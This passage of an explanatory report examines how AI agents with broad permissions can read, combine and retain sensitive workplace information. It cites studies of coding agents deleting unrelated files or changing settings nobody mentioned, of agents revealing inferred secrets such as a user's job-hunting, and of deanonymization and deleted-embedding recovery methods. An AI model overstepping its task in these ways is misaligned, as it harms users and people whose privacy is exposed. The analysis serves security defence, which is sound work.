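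Even when a user's permissions match her job exactly, they can far exceed what an AI agent needs for one task. Suppose a developer looks after all 30 repositories and her token contains no mistakes. While the assistant summarises one repository's issues, it has nearly 1,200 combinations of tool and repository that it doesn't need. Cleaning up her account would remove none of them. It also wouldn't help anyone work out what access a vague request requires, or which of two minimal sets to grant.

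People also hold more access than each task needs, and organisations rely on them to use it sensibly. The experiments on tool choice give reason to doubt that agents will do the same. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that went beyond a harmless request, for example by deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user hadn't mentioned. This can happen without an attacker or an administrator's error if an agent decides to use a permission that the user has for good reason. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) therefore recommends that security teams record what each agent can do for a particular task, and keep that record open until somebody narrows the access, adds a missing control or accepts the risk.

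## What changes when an agent can read everything it is permitted to read?

An owner will probably notice if an agent deletes a file unrelated to its task, but is less likely to notice if the agent only reads it, because reading leaves the file unchanged. Unnecessary reading used to be a small problem in most organisations because employees had little time for it.

The argument that agents make excess access more dangerous starts from the fact that employees have the time and attention to read far less than their permissions allow. Organisations have relied on this gap to keep badly shared files private, although their access lists don't record it. An agent with an employee's permissions can read so quickly and cheaply that much of the gap disappears without any change to the permissions.

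Suppose a sales manager can open all 500,000 documents on her firm's shared drive, and 50 of them are pay records that somebody put in the wrong folder. If she opens 20 documents a day for 250 days, she sees 5,000 a year, or 1% of the drive. If she picked them at random, she would come across a pay record about once every two years. In practice she opens documents that look useful for sales, so she may never see one. If she asks an agent about pay, it could find most of the 50 records in minutes.

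Ten years without a leak from an open drive is poor evidence about what will happen with agents, because the people using the drive opened only 20 documents a day. A firm with that record may well conclude that its permissions are good enough, though probably few managers ever decided to rely on their staff being too busy to look around.

### The airline clerk and the passenger list

The distinction between looking up individual records and reading all of them is at least as old as Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial. One of their first examples is an airline clerk who can make and cancel reservations for people whose names he can supply. The airline may not want him to print the whole list. If the police ask for a passenger list, it wants the right level of management to review the request.

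Looking up a name and printing the passenger list draw on the same records, so the restriction on printing works only because the clerk knows few names and takes time to type each one. With a list of 100,000 likely names and five seconds per lookup, he would need 139 hours, or more than 17 working days, to rebuild much of the passenger list. A program making 100 lookups a second could do the same in less than 17 minutes.

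Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that a computer need not provide all the protection itself. "Contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" could supply some of it, and in some cases people's lack of knowledge about computers might be enough. Their discussion of passwords shows how such protection can fail. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. They thought it might be adequate if an attacker had to type every guess at a terminal, which would take about 79 working days at five seconds a guess. It would be only a minor barrier against a computer that could try a million guesses a second.

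### Practical obscurity

American lawyers use the term *practical obscurity* for information that is public but hard to find. The idea gained legal weight from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, wanted the FBI's "rap sheet" on Charles Medico, which would list any arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. His family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The requesters asked only for matters of public record, which people could in principle have found in the local justice system.

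The Court ruled that the FBI could keep the rap sheet private. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), a guide for federal agencies, explains the reasoning. The justices described rap sheets as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information", and observed that nobody would need a legal request for the information if it were freely available. They found a strong privacy interest in keeping the compilation private, even though its contents had been public at some place and time.

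In its dictionary entry on *practical obscurity*, the Society of American Archivists lists travel, the passage of time and the limits of indexing as practical barriers to finding and reading public records. Putting records online lowers these barriers. The digital rights group CDT (2002) surveyed state and local courts in the US and found that some were already publishing sensitive personal information online that had long been legally public but "used to be practically obscure".

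The ruling is only a partial precedent for the workplace. The Court decided what the government must hand over to the public, not what an employee may look up, and anyone was still free to visit the courthouses. But the justices recognised obscurity as something worth protecting, and a firm's access list doesn't record it. The list may show that 5,000 people can open a document, but not how many of them know about it or read it.

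### How long would it take to read a whole shared drive?

If each of the 500,000 documents on the sales manager's drive has 800 words, the drive contains 400 million words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 3,470 working days, or nearly 14 years, to read it all. At $200 a day, the reading would cost about $694,000.

AI companies measure text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words and are unrelated to the access tokens used as credentials. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words, so the drive holds about 721 million tokens. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, its current models have a context of one million tokens. That fits about 690 of the documents, so an agent would have to read the drive in batches.

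The research organisation Epoch AI timed how long several models took to start answering prompts of different lengths. For long prompts, most of this delay is probably reading time. Claude Opus 5 took about 21.8 seconds per million tokens, plus a second or two to start. At that rate, a batch of 900,000 tokens, or about 624 documents, would take around 21 seconds, and the 801 batches needed for the whole drive would take 4.7 hours.

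Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, or about $2,880 for the drive. Google Cloud charges the same rate for its Gemini 4 Argon model from 1 December 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model for jobs such as sorting documents, would cost $72 if each prompt stayed within 100,000 tokens, and half that if the customer could wait for the results.

A hundred agents sharing the work could in theory finish in under three minutes, but Anthropic limits how much text a customer can send. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 10 million input tokens a minute as the highest standard limit for Opus 5.5, and about four agents reading at full speed would reach it. At that limit, reading the drive would take 72 minutes, even with a hundred agents.

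Reading is of little use unless the agent keeps something from each batch before starting the next. Writing a 50-word note on every document would take about 45 million tokens. Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so writing would take much longer than reading, and adding agents would save more time.

| Task | One agent | A hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 500,000 documents | 4.7 hours | 72 minutes |
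| Read them and write a 50-word note on each | 10 days | 2.4 hours |

The notes would add about $900 at Opus 5.5 prices. A hundred agents is also realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model coordinated hundreds of other agents, and sometimes more than a thousand, in the company's own tests.

These estimates combine the speed of one model with the price of its successor. They also leave out the time to download files, convert scanned pages and repeat failed requests. But even if the true time and cost were ten times higher, a hundred agents could read the drive and take notes in about a day, for roughly a twentieth of the human reader's cost.

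### What workplace assistants bring to the surface

When an employee asks an assistant a question, the assistant searches for documents that might answer it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draw on a company's documents and email, searches only what the person asking is allowed to open, so mistakes in that person's permissions can show up in its answers.

In *SharePoint Permissions and Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the IT consultant Katai (2026) described a client in Florida with 25 staff. Just before the firm turned Copilot on, his team found 14 sites and folders shared with everyone in the company, including the one where finance kept payroll summaries. They logged in as an ordinary sales employee and asked Copilot to summarise the most recent compensation documents. Copilot did so and linked to the source. The employee could have opened the file all along, so Copilot had not bypassed any permission.

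Syskit (2026), which sells software for managing access in Microsoft 365, commissioned Censuswide to survey 327 people responsible for such systems at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions first. The article's title is slightly overstated, because some of the others had done a partial review.

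The same survey suggests that a review would have found many problems. It found that 41% of organisations had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction, and 35% still made former employees' files available to current users. Although 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could produce a full access report for an auditor within an hour.

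Syskit's chief executive, Toni Frankola, said AI agents had removed the friction that once made accidental access to sensitive files less likely. The survey didn't test this claim. It found that 39% of organisations had confirmed a security incident linked to wrong settings or excess access in the previous two years, but the question covered Microsoft 365 incidents whether or not they involved AI.

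Katai and Syskit both sell help with permissions, and neither measured how often employees come across files they shouldn't see. To find out, researchers could ask Copilot the same questions from a random sample of accounts, at firms that had not asked for help, and count the sensitive files it returned. They would also have to repeat the test with ordinary search on the same accounts, to see how much exposure Copilot added.

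Microsoft has added tools for finding and hiding such files. *New permissions report available in SharePoint admin center* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a report that shows administrators every site a particular user can access, and suggests using it before giving people Copilot. The report provides much of the user's row in the access matrix. Microsoft also offers Restricted Content Discovery, which can keep a site's files out of Copilot's answers without changing who may open them. This deliberately restores some of the old obscurity, though staff who know where a document is can still read it.

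### Snowden's web crawler

People could collect files in bulk long before AI agents. A search engine finds documents from a few words, and a short script can copy every file its user is permitted to open. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret NSA documents to journalists in 2013, used a tool of this kind.

Snowden was a contractor in Hawaii who helped manage the NSA's computer systems, which gave him broad access to its files, according to Hot Air's *Snowden used low-cost tool to best NSA* (2014). He used a *web crawler*, a program that follows links from page to page and can copy everything it reaches. Time, relaying a New York Times report based on anonymous sources, wrote that he had apparently programmed it to look for particular subjects and follow links to a chosen depth. Investigators thought the agency should have detected this easily. Reason's *Snowden Used Cheap Software to Collect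 NSA Documents* reported that he gained access to roughly 1.7 million documents and continued after officials briefly challenged him.

Anyone with broad permissions and cheap software could therefore already copy far more than they had time to read. A crawler can't understand what it copies, so someone still has to go through the results, but an agent can do that reading too. If the 1.7 million documents averaged 800 words, one person would need about 11,800 working days to read them.

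### Agents don't read everything

Agents usually read much less than they are permitted to. An assistant typically searches for a few promising documents and gives only those to the model. If it picks 20 of the 500,000 documents on a drive, it reads 0.004% of them, and a poor search can miss the most important one.

An agent may also lose track of what it read earlier. Epoch AI noted that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by default condenses its context before the context reaches 272,000 tokens, although the models Epoch AI studied can take 1.05 million. Condensing may remove some of the detail.

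These limits matter most to people who need every relevant document. A lawyer who has to produce all the emails about a contract can't accept a search that misses a fifth of them. But someone curious about a colleague's salary needs only one document that mentions it. If five documents do, and the search has an independent 80% chance of finding each, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

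The small number of documents can also be misleading because the agent's 20 are about whatever the sales manager asked, wherever they were filed, while her own 5,000 a year were mostly about sales.

### Logs and read quotas

An access matrix records whether a principal may read a file, but not how many files it may read in a day. An organisation can add a daily limit, called a *read quota*. The sales manager usually reads 20 documents a day, so she would never notice a quota of 200, but copying the whole drive under that quota would take 2,500 working days.

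The quota has to apply to her and all her agents together. If each of a hundred agents had its own allowance of 200, they could read the drive in 25 days. The system also has to count the text that reaches the model, because an assistant may search a prebuilt index and never open the original file.

Legitimate work can also exceed a quota. An agent checking 5,000 contracts under a quota of 200 a day would need 25 days, so the manager would ask for an exception. Somebody would then have to decide whether to grant it, and a slow or careless decision would bring back the problems organisations already have with access requests.

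A quota also does little to protect a small number of valuable files. The sales manager could read all 50 misplaced pay records in one day and still have 150 documents of her quota left. The firm could count each pay record as 50 documents, which would limit her to four a day, but it would first have to identify the pay records, and it could then move them to the right folder instead.

AI companies' rate limits are too loose to serve as read quotas. Anthropic's exist to prevent misuse and manage capacity, and they count tokens rather than files. At the lowest standard limit for Opus 5.5, 2 million input tokens a minute, an agent could read almost 1,400 of the documents every minute.

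Logs can help an organisation discover heavy reading afterwards, if they are detailed enough. RK (2026) wrote in *AI agents are exposing a security gap* that many teams don't record an agent's intermediate steps closely enough to work out after an incident what it did and why. Heavy reading may also become harder to recognise as a warning sign. A person who opened 5,000 files in an hour would stand out in most offices, but an agent might open files at that rate every day as part of its job.

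### Exposure without a culprit

An employee with a workplace assistant can uncover a confidential file by accident, without the plan, technical skill or unusually powerful account that Snowden had. She might ask how the firm's pay compares with its competitors' and receive a summary of her colleagues' salaries. An agent writing a report for her whole team might also find the salaries by itself and include them. It could even work out something confidential from several files that are harmless separately.

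When an organisation weighs the expected harm of granting a permission against that of withholding it, it should therefore count accidental exposure as well as misuse. Suppose a leak of a folder would cost $100,000 and closing the folder to most staff would cost $50 in expected inconvenience. If the chance that someone finds and misuses it is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $10, so the firm is right to leave the folder open.

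If agents raise that chance to 1 in 100, the expected harm becomes $1,000 and the firm should close the folder. The same may be true of thousands of other folders, including many whose owners left years ago. These folders stay open until somebody reviews them, because the firm weighed the risk with only human readers in mind.

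## What can be inferred from many documents that no single document reveals?

A firm can correctly judge the risk of each folder separately and still expose a secret that isn't in any of them. Suppose a company is planning to merge with a competitor in Leeds, and an executive assistant can read three documents that together suggest the merger. The chief executive's travel calendar shows three trips to Leeds in a month. A law firm's invoices include 200 hours of advice on competition law. The finance director and two investment bankers are on the user list for a data room, a secure website for sharing confidential papers during a deal.

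Each document has an innocent explanation. The trips could be sales visits, a regulator could be asking questions, and the data room could be for a loan. Suppose the chance of a merger in any given month is 1 in 1,000, and each clue is 20 times as likely to appear if the company is planning one. If the clues are independent, one raises the chance to about 2%, two to 29% and all three to 89%. Anyone who reads all three could buy shares before the announcement.

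*Aggregation* means learning something sensitive by combining items that are each permitted and harmless alone. *Inference* means working out something that no document states, and it can take only one document. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, makes a similar distinction but calls aggregation "composition". It describes composition as the privacy failure that is most specific to agents and least prevented by controls on individual steps.

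### Either document, but not both

An access matrix cannot express the rule "either of these documents, but not both", because the rule depends on what a person has already read and the matrix records only what she may read. For one person and two documents, A and B, an administrator can allow neither, A only, B only, or both. Allowing only A keeps her out of B even if she never opens A, and allowing both lets her combine them.

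Least privilege doesn't solve this either. If the assistant's job is to book travel, pay invoices and manage the data room's accounts, permission to read all three documents belongs in N, the set of permissions her job requires. Her access can match N exactly and still let her infer the merger.

The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of documents. A set of 1,000 readable documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Banks already struggle to find toxic combinations of staff permissions, even though most employees have far fewer permissions than documents they can read. A person who reads 20 documents in a day has 190 pairs to connect, while an agent with 690 documents in its context has 237,705.

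### Salaries, postcodes and mosaics

The 1975 tutorial mentioned one version of this problem but left it to other researchers. People who can see statistics from a salary file, but no individual salary, might still work out individual entries with statistical tests. For example, if ten people earn $60,000 on average and the nine without Ana earn $58,000 on average, Ana earns $600,000 − $522,000 = $78,000.

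Removing names from records has a similar weakness. For *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Many hospital records that states collected for research omitted names but included the last three details, so anyone could match the two lists. Sweeney called such a combination a *quasi-identifier*, a set of details that together single out one person or nearly so. Cambridge had only 54,805 voters, but there were 365,000 possible combinations of these details. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that the combination was probably unique for 87% of Americans.

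Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got lower figures than Sweeney's, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the difference because Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about its methods. Golle's calculation assumes that births are spread evenly over the year. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a postcode, the share with a birthday nobody else in the group has is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. This share is 76% for a group of 100 and 25% for a group of 500.

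Identifying someone from a unique combination of details also requires a second list that links those details to names. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reported a later test by Sweeney on volunteers who had shared their DNA data. About 579 of them gave their postcode, birth date and sex, and Sweeney's team named 241 (42%). The project that held the data confirmed 97% of the names. A firm usually has such a second list. A staff survey without names may give each person's office, grade and start date, and the staff directory may give the same details with names.

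Intelligence agencies call this kind of reasoning the *mosaic theory*. The legal scholar David Pozen published a detailed history of it in 2005. By his definition, quoted in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, items of little or no use to their holder can become significant when combined with others. The US government uses the theory to justify keeping individually harmless documents secret, and according to Just Security it has done so more often since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

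Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considered the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but noted that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen thought it essentially valid but found that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could prove wrong. Almost any document might complete some unknown mosaic, so an organisation that always followed the argument would share almost nothing.

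### The Chinese Wall rule

To prevent one kind of dangerous combination of information, financial firms have long barred analysts who have seen one client's confidential plans from advising that client's competitor. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), turned this into a rule that a computer could enforce. At the time, the UK Stock Exchange's version of the requirement had the force of law.

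The system first sorts its files. All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of companies that compete with each other form a *conflict of interest class*. The system also keeps a record of every file each person has read. It grants a request if the person has already read something from the same company, or has read nothing from any company in that class. In Brewer and Nash's example, the firm holds data on one bank and two competing oil companies:

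| Request | Already read | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company-A | nothing | allow |
| Bank-A | Oil Company-A | allow, because the bank is in another class |
| Oil Company-B | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | refuse, because it competes with Oil Company-A |
| Oil Company-A again | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | allow |

If the analyst had opened Oil Company-B first, the system would have blocked access to Oil Company-A instead. The analyst chooses freely at the start, but each choice rules out some later ones. An access matrix can't express this "either, but not both" rule.

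Brewer and Nash compared their rule with the labels used in military systems, which fix in advance what each person may read. Suppose one analyst falls ill and a manager wants another to take over a client. The labels show which clients the second analyst may read about, but not whether she has already read a competitor's files. Giving every analyst access to every client would let them choose freely among clients, but would no longer prevent them from reading the files of competing clients.

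A second rule stops people from writing to one company's files if they can read another company's undisguised data. Otherwise, an analyst could copy Oil Company-A's plans into Bank-A's files, where a colleague who worked on Bank-A and Oil Company-B could read them. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, found this rule very restrictive because a user could write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposed adding new conflicts as information spreads.

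The policy also needs enough staff. Covering five competing car makers requires at least five analysts, and if all five have read Oil Company-A's files, nobody can open Oil Company-B's. Brewer and Nash warned against treating each program a person runs as a separate reader, because the person could then use two programs to read rival companies' files. Someone with two AI agents could do the same if each agent were treated as a separate reader.

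The rule works because a firm can list which of its clients compete, but it fits the merger poorly. If the firm put the calendar, the invoices and the user list in one class, an assistant that opened one would be barred from the other two and could no longer check travel costs against invoices. Brewer and Nash also set inference aside by assuming that firms could disguise a company's data well enough for analysts to make general comparisons without identifying the company.

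### What language models infer from public posts

Language models reduce the work needed for both inference and matching. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) traces the recent work to a 2023 study by Robin Staab and colleagues, in which models inferred people's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts with high accuracy. In one well-known example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer that the writer lives in Melbourne and is in their late forties. In 2025, AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating agents, extracted personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy.

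Lermen and colleagues went further and tried to identify the writers. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, then gave an agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1–4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

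They also tested matching on a larger scale, looking for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised every account, a search by meaning picked the 100 closest candidates for each person, and stronger models chose among them and gave each choice a confidence score. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the system's answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. The search alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method, adapted from one that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

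Another of their tests shows that people become easier to match as they reveal more. The researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match users across them. At 90% precision, meaning nine in ten matches were correct, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments may overstate the danger to careful people, because someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide. They tested one set of texts whose subjects were truly anonymous, interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify this.

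In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent build profiles of real people from public traces, starting from little more than a name and an employer. More than 90% of the facts were accurate, and each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The researchers also described how combining public information could unmask an anonymous account. For example, a student posts about a first paper at a named conference with the personal details covered up, then mentions food near campus in a post that shows the city. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers may be enough to identify the student.

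Public posts are an imperfect substitute for company files, because company documents usually have names on them already and the secret is more often a plan or a problem than someone's identity. But the method of collecting weak clues and checking them against each other would be much the same.

### When an agent combines what its tools return

A few experiments, all with invented data, come closer to office work. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent preparing a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge on a bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job, although nobody has attacked the agent or asked it about job-hunting.

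The researchers wrote 1,000 cases in which the results of two to five tools together supported a sensitive conclusion, but no single tool's results did. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion required two sources to 93.4% when it required five.

Every source that contributed a clue also contained something the task needed, so cutting the agent's permissions to exactly N would have prevented none of these leaks. Privacy instructions helped only a little. The best of the three tested reduced the leak rate of four models from 89.4% to 86.7% with reasoning switched off, and from 81.4% to 69.8% with it on. Because Qiao and colleagues designed every case to contain a secret, these figures don't show how often agents reveal one in ordinary work.

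An agent can also reveal secrets through its web searches. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read documents from three fictional companies and searched the web. A second model saw only the searches and tried to infer what was in the documents. In one case, an agent searched twice for a grocer's traffic growth in 2020, then ran a search involving the figure 15%. The second model could conclude that the grocer's traffic had grown by 15%.

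The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways and tested it on tasks that needed several linked answers:

| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks that leaked private information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Rewarded for success | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Rewarded for success, penalised for leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the agent only to succeed made it search more and so leak more. With the penalty, it named the company in 16.8% of its searches, down from 42.9%. The leak rate also depended on which model did the inferring and judging. On a sample of 100 tasks, the untrained agent leaked in 38.3% by the researchers' usual measure, but in 52.0% when the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 filled that role, so a search that looks safe today may reveal more to a better model later.

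Splitting the information among several agents doesn't remove the problem. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave each agent one harmless table, such as customers' names or their purchases, and had an attacker question the agents in turn. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the three defending models blocked only 31–39% of the sensitive questions. Agents that also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn blocked 89–97%, but completed fewer legitimate requests. The attacker had a correct plan from the start, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

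Limits on each agent are not enough, because pieces of information that reveal little separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose one agent holds a random number from 0 to 99, say 41, and another holds 37. Neither number alone reveals Ana's salary, but their sum gives it in thousands of dollars, $78,000. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows more generally that a chain of agents passing work along can leak much more than the limit set for any one of them.

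### How good are agents at finding hidden facts?

The most realistic simulation of a company suggests that agents still miss a lot. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) simulates a financial technology firm with 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents, spread over copies of ordinary business software. It poses eight questions whose answers depend on facts that no document states. In one, the sales records list timing as the reason for a lost deal, but on a call the customer blames an outage, which the agent then has to find in the support tickets.

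The experiment tested six models, each in two agent programs, and ran every question three times. The best agent answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, while four of the six models got at most 6 right with either program. On the two hardest questions, which required choosing between similar records, the agents succeeded once in 84 combined attempts. The facts weren't secrets, so the experiment measured the agents' ability rather than any harm. Someone looking for secrets could try many questions and would need correct answers to only some of them.

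Wrong inferences can also do harm. Suppose 100 of a firm's 10,000 employees are looking for another job, and an agent correctly flags 80 of them but also flags 2% of everyone else. It will flag 278 people, and 198 of them (71%) won't be looking for another job. A manager who acted on the list would mostly be punishing people for something they hadn't done.

### Listing the dangerous combinations in advance

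The people who control separate documents can't easily spot a dangerous combination. The calendar looks harmless to the travel team, as do the invoices to the accounts team and the user list to the IT team. In a "compositional" privacy harm, as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines it, each step is legal, removing any step would prevent the harm, and a person who reviewed any single step would be right to approve it. The hardest cases involve several companies, none of which ever holds all the information.

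One reviewer also could not check every combination of documents. At a minute for each pair, 1,000 documents would take about 1,041 eight-hour days, and every new document would add at least 1,000 pairs. Inferring the merger requires three documents, and checking every group of three at the same rate would take well over a thousand years. Even a complete check would miss combinations with outside information, such as the voter list that Sweeney bought.

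The list could reveal secrets. Anyone who saw a rule against reading the Leeds trips, the competition-law invoices and the data-room users together would learn that a merger was likely. Whoever wrote the rule would also have to know about the merger, and companies usually keep such plans from the staff who manage permissions.

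## What happens to information after access to it is withdrawn?

Withdrawing a permission stops future reads but does not affect what somebody has already read. Suppose a sales manager's agent reads a confidential plan on Monday and the plan's owner removes her access on Wednesday. On Thursday the agent can no longer open the plan, but the plan's contents may still be in the agent's context, its notes or a report it wrote on Tuesday.

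Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial discussed an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off immediately may severely disrupt their work. Withdrawing access achieves little if the user is an agent that has already loaded the whole file into its context. To stop the agent from using the contents, the owner would have to end its session and lose the rest of its work. Short-lived credentials likewise end the agent's access but not its use of what it has read.

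### Putting strings on information

The tutorial also described a more ambitious aim, "putting strings on information", which means controlling what people do with information after they receive it. For example, someone who gives a tax adviser details of their income doesn't want the adviser to pass those details to a firm that prepares mailing lists. An access control list can let the adviser read the details, but it can't restrict what the adviser does with them afterwards.

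ADEPT, built by the System Development Corporation, was one of the few computer systems of the time that attempted this. It tracked the classification of everything a program read and labelled the program's output with the highest one. If a program read 99 unclassified files and one Secret file, its output was Secret, even if it had used nothing from the Secret file. The rule is cautious and requires no understanding of the text, but it raises classifications over time, because any program that reads the Secret output will produce more Secret output. Labels that follow data have also been proposed for AI agents.

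### A plan that comes back on day 20

Without such labels, information can reach new people long after its owner has withdrawn access to it. Suppose a firm's personnel department draws up a plan to close the Cardiff office and saves it in a folder that the sales manager can read.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The sales manager's agent reads the plan while preparing a budget. It saves a note in the sales team's shared memory: "No Cardiff costs after June, office closing." |
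| 3 | The personnel department notices the mistake and removes her access to the plan. |
| 8 | The agent writes a planning guide for the team, based on its notes. |
| 12 | The sales manager tells the agent to forget the plan, and it deletes the note from day 1. |
| 20 | A salesman in Cardiff asks the agent to help plan his autumn. It finds the guide and tells him that his office is closing. |

The salesman never had access to the plan, and nobody broke a rule on day 20. The agent opened the guide, which the whole sales team may read, so the system had no reason to check the plan's access control list. The plan's log shows that the sales manager's agent was the last to open it, on day 1, when she still had permission.

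*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent working for a research group learns one scientist's crystallography methods and records them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent reveals the scientist's unpublished work in its summary.

The guide is only one of the places where the plan could survive:

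| Where a copy remains | Who can reach it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user of that session | End the session and clear any cached copies |
| Long-term memory | Everyone whose agent uses that memory | Delete the note and everything based on it |
| Search index | Anyone whose searches return it, or who can copy the index files | Remove the entry and rebuild the index |
| Logs | Administrators and security staff | Redact the text or let the log expire |
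| Sub-agents | Whoever receives their results | Stop each one and discard its context |
| Training data | Potentially every user of the new model | Retrain the model, or train it to suppress the content |

### Context and memory

When an agent condenses its context to make room, the summary can still mention the Cardiff closure after the plan itself is no longer in the context, without any record of where the information came from. Companies that run models may also store the intermediate calculations for text a model has already processed, to avoid repeating them. *PLACEMEM* (2026) points out that a memory system that replaces an outdated sentence usually has no record of the summaries and cached calculations based on the old one.

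Long-term memory has the same problem on a larger scale, because agents write new notes from old ones. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on records of agents using software tools. After the researchers deleted a source, 69.8% to 88.7% of the items derived from it, such as summaries and saved results, were still available to the agent.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured how many secrets an attacker could recover after the messages containing them were deleted. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a model write notes on them, consisting of summaries and facts. The model copied the exact secret into its notes in 60 cases. The researchers then deleted the original messages and gave an attacker all the stored files and current encryption keys. The attacker recovered 70 of the secrets.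 When the researchers instead encrypted each message separately and destroyed its key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model's notes remained readable.

The method makes the encryption key for each note depend on the keys of everything the model had seen when writing it. Destroying one message's key then makes every note based on that message unreadable, including copies in backups. The attacker recovered none of the secrets. Like ADEPT, the method assumes that anything the model saw may have influenced what it wrote.

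It therefore also destroys many harmless notes. If a user deletes a random share p of the messages, a note based on f messages survives with probability (1 − p)ᶠ. When p is 1%, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The system can rewrite lost notes from the messages that remain. But if Alice mentioned her door code in two messages, deleting one of them leaves the code in the other.

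Asking an agent to forget something works poorly. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 such requests to six memory systems and to models that kept the entire conversation in context. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests under a strict test, which required the agent to resist five kinds of trick question and still remember unrelated facts. On the simpler question of whether the agent treated the information as forgotten, scores ranged from 7.1% to 53.6%.

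Most of the requests did not lead to a deletion. The simplest system could not delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as another message. Other systems deleted too much. With one of the models, for example, LangMem also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address.

### Search indexes

To search documents by meaning, many systems convert each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software can partly convert embeddings back into text, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that anyone who can read a store of embeddings can in effect read the documents.

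Deleting an entry from a database may only hide it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia articles into ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, and deleted 500 of them. Searches no longer returned the deleted articles, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the files on disk. In a test on 98 biographies of living people, they converted deleted embeddings back into text and recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places, which is far less than the full documents. The attack requires access to the files or a backup, so a dishonest administrator could carry it out, but the salesman in Cardiff couldn't do so through the agent.

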